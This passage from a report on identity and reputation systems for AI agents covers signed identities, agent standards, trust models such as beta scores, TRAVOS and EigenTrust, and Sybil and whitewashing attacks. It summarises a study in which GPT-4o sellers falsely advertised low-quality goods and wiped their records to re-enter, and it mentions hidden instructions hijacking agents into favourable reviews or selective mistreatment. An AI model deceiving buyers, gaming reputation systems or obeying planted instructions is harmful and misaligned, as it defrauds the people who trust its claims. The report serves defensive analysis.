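The evidence that many accounts shared an owner is firmer. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Li also found that four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in an early sample. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Checking each account's key would not reveal a common operator, so anyone who wants to know whether 88 recommendations are independent also needs to verify who owns the accounts.

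### What identity makes possible

Identity checks are useful despite these gaps because they can stop impersonation. The attackers on ClawHub imitated the names of popular packages, but they could not have forged a publisher's signature. If the bookkeeper's assistant already had the real publisher's key, it could reject the imitation without judging the package's contents.

Verifying identity also makes bans harder to evade. If ClawHub had linked the twelve accounts behind the malicious skills to verified people or companies, it could have removed everything from each owner at once. To return, a banned owner would have needed somebody else's identity, not just a new account.

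Signed records can prove misconduct to people who do not trust the accuser. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents sign numbered records of their dealings. If an agent signs two conflicting records with the same number, anyone can verify the contradiction and blacklist the agent. This catches an agent that gives different accounts to different peers, but not one that tells everybody the same lie.

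A verified owner also gives a victim somebody to hold liable. Ramil and colleagues propose having a responsible person sign a time-limited authorisation, so that the owner cannot later deny having authorised the agent. But Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. At a conference panel covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. The law on delegation might also apply, but it was written with human representatives in mind. Verifying the owner's identity would give the bookkeeper someone to sue and some evidence, but it would not guarantee that she could recover her money.

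Verifying an agent's identity is perhaps most useful after the first encounter. When a stranger's agent first contacts the assistant, a valid signature barely changes the estimate of trust, because honest and dishonest strangers can both sign. If the assistant can recognise the same peer later, it can take the peer's earlier conduct into account, even without learning anyone's legal name. Wang and colleagues use signed records in this way, as the basis for trust scores and blacklists.

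### The costs to privacy and open entry

Others can track an agent that uses the same identifier everywhere. Anyone who collected the posts and requests of the bookkeeper's assistant could learn about her clients, software and working hours, and a verified name would link all of this to her. Centralised identity also concentrates power. Saavedra Martinez warns that when a few providers handle most logins, they come close to a monopoly on digital trust.

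Zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial solution. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, a person can prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. An agent could similarly prove that a verified person stands behind it without naming that person. For bans to be effective, the system would also have to limit how many proofs one person can obtain. Holding that person liable after serious harm would require some way to recover the name. An issuer could hold the names and release them only on a court order, but users would then have to trust the issuer.

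Verification also makes it harder to join a platform. A large company can easily obtain credentials, but a hobbyist, or someone in a country that the issuers do not serve, may be unable to. Ramil and colleagues add that a central registrar is poorly suited to agents that operators copy and retire at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other. DIDs avoid this problem because anyone can create one, but a dishonest operator can just as easily discard an identifier with a bad reputation and create many more.

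A platform could let unverified agents read and post but require a verified owner before an agent can publish installable packages or take payments. The bookkeeper's assistant could apply a similar rule, reading posts from anyone but installing software only from publishers it can identify. Newcomers could still take part in discussions, and verification would apply only to the activities that can cause the most damage.

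### Where the standards stand in late 2026

A2A, now at version 1.0, has rules for signing Agent Cards, but operators can still publish unsigned cards. Otsuka and colleagues rate A2A as a partial solution because a signature protects the card's integrity, while other protocols have to handle authorisation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. In its draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), published on 5 February, it asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

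The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by the head of NIST's identity programme. NIST has published a summary of the feedback and will cover consumer uses as well as companies' internal systems, according to Biometric Update's report from Authenticate 2026, another conference where Galluzzo spoke. It is still looking for baseline requirements, including how to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish who delegated authority to them. Most respondents want to adapt existing standards rather than invent new ones. A public comment by astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add DIDs, arguing that the paper concentrated on corporate systems and neglected open networks, a category that includes Moltbook.

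The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is developing standards for agents that log in and shop for their users. On 28 April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and plans for payment specifications, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as chairs of the authentication group and members from Mastercard and Visa as chairs of the payments group. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the work as under way. It aims to let agents sign in without holding their users' passwords and to let users revoke the agents' access.

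In September, the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remained unresolved "who or what is really on the other end" when an agent starts a transaction. FIDO's work would help a shop confirm that the bookkeeper had approved a purchase by her assistant. It is less suited to helping her assistant decide whether to believe a stranger's post about an invoice converter, because the package can do damage without a purchase.

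## How do reputation systems turn past behaviour into trust?

Once the bookkeeper's assistant can recognise a peer, it needs a rule for turning their past dealings into an estimate of how far to trust that peer. Researchers began writing such rules in the 1990s, long before agents ran on language models. The rules were meant first for software agents that traded services, and later for peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files without a central server.

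Stephen Marsh made an early attempt to calculate trust in his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994). Drawing on sociology and psychology, he represented trust as a number between −1 and +1 and separated an agent's general trust in a peer from its trust in that peer in a particular situation. The agent calculates situational trust by multiplying its general trust by how much it stands to gain and by how important the matter is. It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises with the perceived risk and falls with the peer's perceived competence. Later models kept the idea that trust is a number and depends on the task. However, Marsh derived his formulas by reasoning about people, and a designer has to supply most of the values.

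### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, started from statistics. Suppose a peer has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well, and that before any dealings every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, a beta distribution describes what an observer should believe about that probability. Its mean is the peer's score:

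(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A stranger starts with a score of 1/2. A peer with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, a little below its success rate of 0.875, because the formula in effect adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. These additions affect the score a lot at first, but hardly at all after a hundred dealings. If an outcome is only partly good, the customer splits it between *r* and *s*. A platform pools the experience of several customers by adding up their totals.

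The bookkeeper's threshold for installing the converter was 1,000/1,005, or about 0.995. After *r* good outcomes and no bad ones, a publisher's score is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + 2), so it takes 199 good outcomes to reach the threshold. A single bad outcome raises that to 399. A higher starting score helps only slightly. If the assistant started every new publisher at 0.95 and gave that score the weight of 20 past outcomes, a publisher would still need 181 good outcomes and no bad ones.

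The score is also only an average over the publisher's possible rates of good behaviour. After 199 good outcomes and no bad ones, there is still a 37% chance that the publisher's real rate is below the threshold.

Old outcomes may be a poor guide to a peer that has changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which shrinks the existing totals each time a new outcome arrives. They illustrate it with a peer that behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. Without forgetting, this peer ends with a score of 0.5, the same as a stranger's. With a factor of 0.9, its score drops below 0.5 at the seventh bad outcome and ends at about 0.14.

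Forgetting also limits how much trust a peer can earn. With a factor of 0.9, an unbroken run of good outcomes adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10. The publisher's score therefore cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.917, and never reaches the bookkeeper's threshold of 0.995. Reaching it would require a factor above about 0.995. An outcome from 138 dealings ago would then still count half as much as the latest one, so the assistant would be slow to notice a change in the publisher's behaviour.

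Reputation is therefore better suited to frequent, low-stakes dealings than to rare, high-stakes ones. In a sandbox, where the bookkeeper's threshold is only 0.8, four good outcomes are enough to reach it, with or without forgetting. Mistakes there do little harm, and the evidence arrives quickly. If she gave an agent full access to her passwords, she would have to risk a thousand dollars 199 times to collect the evidence herself.

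### Learning from other customers

She could instead rely on 199 other customers, if their reports are accurate. Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to reports from agents with weak reputations. For example, if a witness has a record of three good outcomes and no bad ones, its report of one good outcome counts as half a good outcome. Reports from a witness with no record have no effect.

Some reputation systems treat good conduct as a sign of honest reporting, though a reliable seller might still lie about a competitor. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) is a trust model for agents that work for different organisations and trade services under contracts. It rates witnesses by whether their earlier opinions proved accurate.

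An agent using TRAVOS starts with its own record of a peer. It calculates the beta score and its confidence in that score, which is the probability that the peer's true rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. If the confidence is too low, it asks other agents about the peer.

Suppose a witness tells the bookkeeper's assistant that a publisher's packages work well 90% of the time. TRAVOS can divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, which puts this opinion in the top band, from 0.8 to 1. The assistant checks how earlier cases turned out when the same witness gave an opinion in that band. If nine out of ten went well, a beta distribution built from those cases has 68% of its probability inside the band, so the witness gets a weight of 0.68. If only five out of ten went well, the weight is about 0.01. A witness with no history gets 0.2, because the probability is spread evenly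 over the five bands.

The assistant uses the weight to pull the opinion towards 0.5, which represents no information. The claim of 90% becomes 0.77 from the first witness, 0.58 from the unknown one and almost exactly 0.5 from the unreliable one. TRAVOS also shrinks the amount of experience a doubtful witness claims, because a witness could otherwise outweigh everyone else by inventing a long history. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a record of about 800 dealings with a score of 0.66 falls to 0.51 when someone adds a claim of about 10,000 dealings, half of them bad.

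Teacy and colleagues tested the model in a simulated market of 101 providers, whose true reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The customer had no experience of its own and relied on 20 witnesses. Some were accurate, some made random errors, and some lied to mislead the customer as much as possible, for example by reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. The researchers compared the model with an extended version of the beta system that discards opinions too far from the majority, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

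When witnesses lied, TRAVOS's estimates were always at least as accurate as the beta system's, and they improved as the customer learned which witnesses to ignore. The beta system did not learn from experience, so its estimates did not improve. When half of the witnesses lied, both systems were still more accurate than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for everyone. When all of them lied, both were less accurate than that assumption, though TRAVOS was still more accurate than the beta system. The beta system was slightly more accurate than TRAVOS only when every witness made random errors and the customer had little experience of those witnesses, because random errors largely cancel out.

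TRAVOS needs time to recognise liars. In another test, half of the witnesses lied and the customer had seen only ten outcomes per witness. For a while, TRAVOS did worse when it combined witness reports with the customer's own experience than when it used that experience alone. The problem disappeared at 20 outcomes per witness. On a forum full of accounts that are a few days old, few witnesses would have that much history.

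### Several kinds of evidence

A new agent may have no history with a peer and no idea whom to ask about it. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes FIRE, a model that combines four sources of information about a peer so that at least one is usually available.

| Source | What the bookkeeper's assistant would use | Main weakness |
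|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | Its own earlier dealings with the publisher | It has none at first |
| Role-based trust | Rules from its owner, such as to expect honesty from her other agents | Only as good as the rule |
| Witness reputation | Reports it collects from other customers | Witnesses may be hard to find, or may lie |
| Certified reputation | Signed references that the publisher supplies | The publisher shows only its best ones |

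Ratings in FIRE run from −1 to +1, and each source produces a weighted average. Older ratings count less, and the designer chooses how quickly they lose weight, for example half in five days. Each average has a reliability value, which is higher when there are many recent ratings and lower when they disagree. The agent then combines the four averages, giving more weight to the reliable ones and to the sources its owner considers important.

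Certified reputation was the main novelty. After each job, a provider asks the customer for a signed rating and keeps it, much as a job applicant collects references. The next customer can see these ratings immediately, without searching for witnesses. Huynh and colleagues accept that the ratings will probably make a provider look better than it is.

Huynh and colleagues simulated 500 customers choosing among 100 providers of good, ordinary, bad or erratic quality, with each interaction bringing the customer a benefit between −10 and +10. Customers that used only their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to reach a reasonable level of benefit, which was still less than customers that used references got after five. Every agent reported honestly, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic for an open system, so the result only shows how quickly references can help when they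 are genuine.

The customers also learned by experimenting. They often tried unfamiliar providers early in the simulation, and later mostly returned to the best ones they had found. An agent can learn this way when a bad choice means a poor result from one job, but the bookkeeper's assistant cannot safely learn about publishers by installing their packages with full access.

### One score for the whole network

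EigenTrust calculates a single list of scores that everyone can use, whereas in TRAVOS and FIRE every agent forms its own opinion of a peer. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks full of fake files. The algorithm assumes that peers who supply good files probably also give honest opinions about others, so it weights each peer's opinions by that peer's own trust score. Since that score depends on other peers' opinions, the algorithm has to calculate all the scores together.

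Each peer first subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and sets negative results to zero. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. No peer can then gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. Together, these shares form a table *C*, in which each row lists one peer's trust in all the others. The scores *t* are the solution of

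*t* = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t* + *a* *p*,

where *C*ᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that it collects the trust each peer receives. The list *p* contains the pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network, and *a* is the share of trust that always goes back to them.

Take three peers, X, Y and Z, of which only X is pre-trusted, and let *a* be 0.2. X has had eight more good downloads than bad ones from Y and two more from Z, so it gives Y a share of 0.8 and Z a share of 0.2. Y has downloaded only from X and gives X all its trust. Z has downloaded only from Y and gives Y all its trust. The calculation starts with all the trust on X and proceeds in rounds:

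1. X passes on 80% of its trust. Y receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and Z receives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.20 goes to the pre-trusted peers, which here means back to X.
2. All three pass on 80% of what they now have in the same way. X receives 0.8 × 0.64 from Y plus the fixed 0.20, which makes 0.712. Y receives 0.256 and Z 0.032.
3. Further rounds change the numbers less and less, until they settle at about 0.52 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.08 for Z.

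These scores add up to 1, so they only rank the peers. Y's 0.40 does not mean that 40% of its files are good. Kamvar and colleagues point out that two peers with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre. The bookkeeper could use these scores to choose between two publishers, but she could not compare them with her threshold of 0.995 to decide whether to install anything.

The pre-trusted peers keep a group of cheats from trapping trust among themselves. Without them, any trust that reached a group whose members praise only each other would circulate there forever. With *a* at 0.2, a fifth of it returns to the pre-trusted peers in every round. This works only if none of the pre-trusted peers belongs to the group, so somebody still has to choose them well.

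Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers that always sent fake files and vouched for each other. When 40% of all peers were malicious, about 87% of downloads were fake if users picked a source at random, compared with about 10% with EigenTrust. Roughly half of the fake downloads under EigenTrust would have occurred even without malicious peers, because good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

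Kamvar and colleagues made the chance of choosing a peer as a download source proportional to its score, because a network that always chose the highest-scoring peer would soon depend on that one peer, which would gain more trust with every download. They also reserved 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build up a record. As a result, users downloaded some extra fake files, which they could delete before trying another source.

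### Which model is best?

These experiments cannot show which model is best, because each team built its own simulated world and chose which models to compare with its own. EigenTrust was tested against random choice, for example, and TRAVOS against the beta system. Researchers created the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed to put competing agents in the same environment, and held competitions with it from 2006 to 2008. The agents played art appraisers who knew some periods better than others, and the one that earned the most money won. They could buy opinions from each other about paintings and about other appraisers' reliability.

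The common environment made results comparable, but ranking agents by earnings compared whole agents, not just their trust models. An appraiser's earnings also depended on how much it spent on its own appraisals and whether it sold honest opinions to its rivals, so winning was weak evidence that an agent's trust model was good. To measure the trust model's effect, a designer would have to run the same agent with different trust models.

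A trust model also needs more than accuracy among ordinary customers. Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* lists criteria that Karen Fullam, one of the testbed's designers, and her colleagues proposed for judging trust models. A model should cover several aspects of behaviour, settle quickly, describe peers accurately, adapt when they change and need little computing. Salehi-Abari and White say researchers have paid little attention to agents that try to exploit the model itself. They propose adding exploitation resistance, meaning an attacker cannot profit even if it knows how the model works and what settings it uses.

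### Do the models' assumptions hold for language-model agents?

None of these simulations involved language models. The reputation models can still work for today's agents, since their arithmetic is the same whatever kind of program a peer is. But the results depend on the quality of the records, and therefore on four assumptions about how good and bad outcomes are recorded.

The first assumption is that the harmed party notices the harm. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out by playing it. But a malicious invoice converter can produce a perfect spreadsheet while copying the bookkeeper's passwords, and her assistant would record a good outcome. Suppose a publisher steals from 2% of its customers, and one victim in ten notices. Its record would show 99.8% good outcomes, which is above her threshold, although installing its package would cost her about 15 dollars on average. More reports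 would not correct this error, because unnoticed thefts would still be recorded as good outcomes. The assumption is safer where the assistant can check the result itself, for example by comparing the totals in the spreadsheet with those on the invoices.

The models also assume that the victim knows whom to blame. In TRAVOS, each outcome belongs to one contract with one provider. The bookkeeper's assistant might read hundreds of posts in a day, store some in its memory and leak a password weeks later without being able to tell which post caused the leak. Even if the assistant traces the theft to the converter, the fault could lie with the package's writer, its publisher or the agent that recommended it.

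Blaming the nearest party does encourage it to check what it passes on. In EigenTrust, a peer loses reputation for passing on a fake file even if somebody else made it, so honest users have a reason to remove fakes from their folders. Likewise, agents that lost reputation for recommending malicious packages would have a reason to check packages first.

The third assumption is honest reporting, and people don't always meet it. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites research on eBay which found that ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other also tended to match, which suggests that users returned favours and took revenge. An AI agent could misreport because its owner told it to praise business partners, or because a package that had taken control of it made it write a favourable review.

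Paying agents for their reports might encourage honesty. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which brokers buy reports from agents and resell them, at prices that make agents gradually lose money if they report falsely. The scheme allows only two verdicts, honest or cheating, and its guarantee may not hold for finer ratings. It could make agents report what they observed, but their reports would still omit anything they failed to notice.

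The beta system adds up reports as if they were independent, so it can overestimate how much evidence even honest reports provide. If 199 agents run on the same language model and all overlook the same hidden instruction, their reports are closer to one observation than to 199 independent ones.

The final assumption is that the peer's character is stable. Teacy and colleagues assume that a provider's behaviour stays the same over time, though they call this unsafe in many cases. The basic form of TRAVOS also assumes that a provider treats all customers alike. A language-model agent's behaviour can change when its owner swaps the model behind an unchanged key, and a hidden instruction can make it mistreat one customer while it serves the rest well. Forgetting older evidence helps against a lasting change, though only after the first few victims. It doesn't help against an agent that misbehaves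 once and then returns to normal.

A peer that occasionally does harm can end up with a better record than an honest peer. In a variation of their simulation, Kamvar and colleagues had malicious peers send good files half of the time, and the share of fake downloads rose to 28%, although only 27% of peers were malicious. They also describe a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file, and acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address this case. Such a peer would earn a balance of 98 from 100 downloads, while the honest peers in the simulation, which make mistakes 5% of the time, would average 90.

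Jøsang and Ismail report that three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. A platform that uses the beta system can give more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions, so that small deals don't build up credit for large ones. A publisher would then earn little trust from trivial packages. But few publishers would have a long record with packages that can reach passwords, so the bookkeeper would have the least evidence about the packages that could harm her most.

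## How are reputation systems cheated, and what limits the damage?

The men who tried to sell the fake painting on eBay built up their ratings partly by rating each other. In a Sybil attack, one attacker can do this alone by running many accounts. How well a scoring rule can resist this depends on how hard or expensive it is to create a new identity, and on whether the rule assigns some peers more trust than others from the start.

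### What cheap identities make impossible

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked whether a network without a central authority can ensure that every identity belongs to a different participant. He assumed that participants know each other only through messages and have limited computing power, storage and bandwidth. Under these assumptions, they can test identities only by making each one prove it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute.

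An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass this test with 50 identities. If the tests take place at different times, even an ordinary computer can pass them one after another under any number of names. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can admit the rest itself. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, unless participants have nearly equal resources and all take the test at once, which he considered unrealistic for a large network.

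Moltbook's CAPTCHA has the same weakness, because one program can pass it for a thousand accounts. An authority that verifies people or companies avoids Douceur's result, but it somewhat reduces privacy and makes the platform less open to newcomers.

Free identities cause trouble even if nobody uses more than one at a time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members are paired at random each round and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but members can freely drop their names and return as newcomers.

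Let *g* be what a member gains by cheating once, *V*(old) the value of carrying on under a good name, and *V*(new) the value of starting again under a fresh one. Cheating fails to pay only if

*g* ≤ *V*(old) − *V*(new).

If the community treated newcomers as well as established members, the right-hand side would be zero, and anybody could cheat in every round and come back. Newcomers must therefore do worse than established members by at least *g*. Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so honest newcomers must do worse too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment at first. By this standard, the beta score is too generous to newcomers, since a peer with one good outcome and three bad ones can raise its score from 0.33 to 0.5 by registering again.

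To avoid this drawback, Friedman and Resnick also suggested that a trusted intermediary could give each person one free pseudonym that the person cannot replace, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This again requires a central authority.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, asked whether a better formula could solve the problem. They represented a network as a set of peers joined by arrows, each with a number for how much one peer trusts another. A reputation function turns this picture into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping the peers' names changes nothing. The attacker can create any number of Sybils (fake identities) and any arrows between them, but it cannot create arrows from honest peers. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function can stop such an attacker from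 gaining, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Take a network in which the attacker ranks below some popular publisher.
2. The attacker registers one Sybil for every peer in the network and copies every arrow, so that the Sybils form an exact replica.
3. The publisher and its double now have identical positions, so a symmetric function must give them the same score.
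4. The attacker therefore controls an identity that ranks as high as the publisher.

Xia and Wang (2026) note in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* that the result covers scores like those of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

An asymmetric function can resist the attack because it starts from particular peers. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant calculates scores from its own position. It has arrows to peers it knows but none to the replica, so the function can tell the publisher from its double. One such function gives each arrow a limited capacity and scores a peer by how much trust can flow to it from the assistant. Trust can reach the Sybils only through arrows from honest peers to the attacker. If those arrows have a total capacity of 3, no Sybil can score above 3, however many Sybils the attacker creates.

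Asymmetry alone does not prevent Sybil attacks. In the three-peer EigenTrust example, Z could raise its score from 0.08 to about 0.18 by giving all its trust to a Sybil that returned it. Scores calculated from one agent's position also leave out honest newcomers, because nobody that agent knows trusts them yet.

### Cheating under one name

An attacker can also cheat with a single identity, and Kerr (2007) catalogued the ways in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*. A seller might complete five honest sales of one dollar each and then take $1,000 for goods that never arrive. On eBay, the seller would still have 83% positive ratings, because eBay counted each rating equally. A seller can also exploit the delay before ratings arrive, which was typically one to three weeks on eBay. Until the first bad rating arrives, only the seller knows about the fraud,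 so it can use its good reputation to cheat any number of buyers. A seller about to leave the market no longer needs its reputation, so it has little reason to stay honest.

Kerr found several weaknesses of this kind in every trust model he surveyed. An agent that relies only on its own experience is safe from late or false ratings, but it learns about a cheat only by falling victim to one. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009), Kerr and Robin Cohen later documented how strategic agents defeat trust and reputation systems.

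In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether sellers run by a language model would use the same openings. Each simulated market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and lasted ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned a seller $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. The researchers instructed sellers to maximise profit and told them they could advertise any quality they liked.

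To measure intentions, the researchers asked every seller multiple-choice questions in every round and kept the questions out of the sellers' memory. Each question described one weakness and offered two answers, only one of which exploited it. The table shows the average over five runs.

| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Exploiting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheats just before leaving | 100% |
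| Re-entry | Drops a bad record and starts again | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Cheats before any ratings exist | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Builds a record cheaply, then exploits it | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Cheats before the ratings arrive | 16.2% |

The questions pointed out each loophole to the sellers, although Lei and colleagues describe the exploitation as autonomous. In the exit question, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations. The 100% therefore shows what GPT-4o chooses when honesty has no further reward, not how often it plans an exit unprompted. The value imbalance question asked whether sellers would cut prices to gain a reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". A seller who discounted honestly could also have said yes, and sellers in this market couldn't set prices.

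The sellers' actions are better evidence. When only ratings restrained them, 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, and they wiped their records and re-entered about 11 times per run. In a second set of results for the ratings-only market, 13% of units were falsely advertised. Low-quality production in that set peaked in the first round and then stayed roughly level, without the late rise that the sellers' answers about exit suggested.

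Buyers also had enough money to buy everything on offer, and did so regardless of ratings. A bad rating therefore did not reduce a seller's income, and the most profitable strategy was to cheat on every unit. The simulation shows that GPT-4o sellers cheat some of the time when cheating is profitable, but it cannot show how well ratings would restrain them if buyers avoided badly rated sellers.

### Borrowing a record from other work

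An agent may be good at one type of task and bad at another, so a platform could keep a separate score for each task type. Most of these scores would then rest on very few results. Xia and Wang studied whether a platform should fill the gaps with evidence from related task types. With two task types, their estimate of an agent's competence at the first is

(*n*₁*o*₁ + *β n*₂*o*₂) / (*n*₁ + *β n*₂).

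Here *n*₁ is the number of results the agent has in the first task type and *o*₁ is its average score, while *n*₂ and *o*₂ are the corresponding figures for the related type. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a related result counts. Suppose a peer has succeeded at one of two invoice conversions and at 18 of 20 data-entry jobs. With *β* = 0.1, the 20 jobs count as two, and the estimate for invoices rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

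A router sends each task to the agent with the highest estimated competence. Xia and Wang judge the router by its regret, which is the true competence of the best available agent minus that of the chosen one, averaged over the task types. Regret is 0 if the router always picks the best agent and close to 1 if it picks useless agents when nearly perfect ones are available.

In simulations with specialised agents, borrowing between related task types cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107 when each agent had one result per task type. The advantage faded as results accumulated, and borrowing between unrelated task types made the choices slightly worse.

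Xia and Wang then attacked the method using the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They added an attacker with a perfect record at note-taking and no record at phone tasks. Since *n*₁ is 0, the estimate for phone tasks becomes *β n*₂*o*₂ / *β n*₂, which is *o*₂. One successful note-taking task was enough to give the attacker a perfect estimate for phone tasks. The router chose the attacker for those tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Failure in one of AppWorld's seven task types could raise average regret by at most 1/7, so the 0.94 appears to be the regret on phone tasks alone.

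Borrowing nothing for an agent with no direct results in the task type brought regret back to 0. Checking the attacker's record would not have exposed it, because the note-taking result could be genuine. Limiting how many note-taking tasks count, or lowering *β*, doesn't help either, since both cancel out of the formula.

This defence is only partial, because the attacker can qualify for borrowing again by attempting one phone task and failing. It then needed 64 successful note-taking tasks to win the phone tasks. Xia and Wang call this trade-off steep, but 64 easy tasks may take a program very little effort. The rule also stops honest agents from borrowing when they are new to a task type. A cautious starting score would help against the original attack. If the beta score's two imaginary outcomes were included, one note-taking success would raise the phone estimate only to 0.52.

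### One reputation, many victims

A seller that cheats one buyer at a time risks its reputation for a single gain. A forum post or skill package can reach thousands of agents before anybody complains. If *N* agents have acted on it by then, its author gains *N* times as much as the seller but still loses only one reputation.

Suppose the publisher of the invoice converter has a good name that would bring it $5,000 in future honest income, and that one customer's stolen passwords are worth $50 to it. Robbing only the bookkeeper would be foolish. Let *g* be the gain per victim and *V* the value of the reputation. Fraud pays when

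*N* × *g* > *V*,

which here means more than 100 victims. If 40 agents an hour install the converter and the first complaint appears after a day, the publisher robs 960 of them and gains $48,000. At the bookkeeper's loss of $1,000 each, the victims together lose $960,000.

The delay before a warning matters more than the share of victims who notice the theft. If only one victim in ten noticed, but immediately warned everybody else, the publisher would rob ten agents on average before the first warning and gain about $500, far less than its reputation is worth. In practice, a victim may discover that passwords were stolen only when somebody uses them, and a patient thief can wait to use them until installations slow down.

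A good reputation makes the problem worse because it attracts more readers, which increases *N*. A platform can respond by making identities more expensive, putting more of the publisher's money at risk, or limiting how many agents the publisher can reach.

### Entry fees and limits on newcomers

An entry fee makes whitewashing and Sybils more expensive. An attacker with a fixed budget can buy only so many identities, and starting again is worthwhile only if each identity earns more than the fee. But an attacker can use one identity to rob many agents. The attackers on ClawHub published 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, so a fee of $100 per account would have cost them $1,200, or about a dollar per skill. A hobbyist who wanted to share one free converter would also have had to pay $100.

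A platform can instead restrict newcomers, for example by capping how many agents can install a new publisher's package until early users have reported back. Such a cap limits *N* directly. ClawHub's rule that accounts had to be more than a week old did not limit *N*, because attackers could wait a week and then publish as many packages as they liked.

Fees and caps work better together. A newcomer has no reputation to lose, so fraud stops being profitable only if the fee is at least the cap on installations times the gain per victim. If the gain is $50 per victim, a $100 fee would justify a cap of two installations, and a cap of 50 would require a $2,500 fee. Honest newcomers would find either combination hard to accept. The cap also makes the first users testers, and it achieves little if they don't notice the theft before the platform lifts the cap.

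Kerr proposed letting the limit grow with a seller's record. In his Trunits system, sellers hold units of trust and need enough of them for each deal. They gain units by dealing honestly and lose them by cheating, so a few one-dollar sales would not qualify anyone for a $1,000 sale. A newcomer with enough units is trusted as much as an established seller. In an extended version, traders can buy and sell the units, so a departing seller can profit from its good name without cheating.

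### Stakes

A stake can be larger than a fee because honest agents get it back. Lei and colleagues let sellers in their market attach an $8 stake to a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and if it was false, the seller lost the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when *p* exceeds one quarter.

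With stakes available, sales of falsely advertised units fell from about 46 to 14 per run, while sellers' profits and buyers' benefits both rose. Money alone doesn't easily explain the fall, because stakes were voluntary and buyers bought everything, so sellers could have cheated without offering a stake. GPT-4o may have responded to how its instructions described the rules. Stakes also made little difference when sellers read a message about a price war, with 8 false sales per run compared with 10 without stakes.

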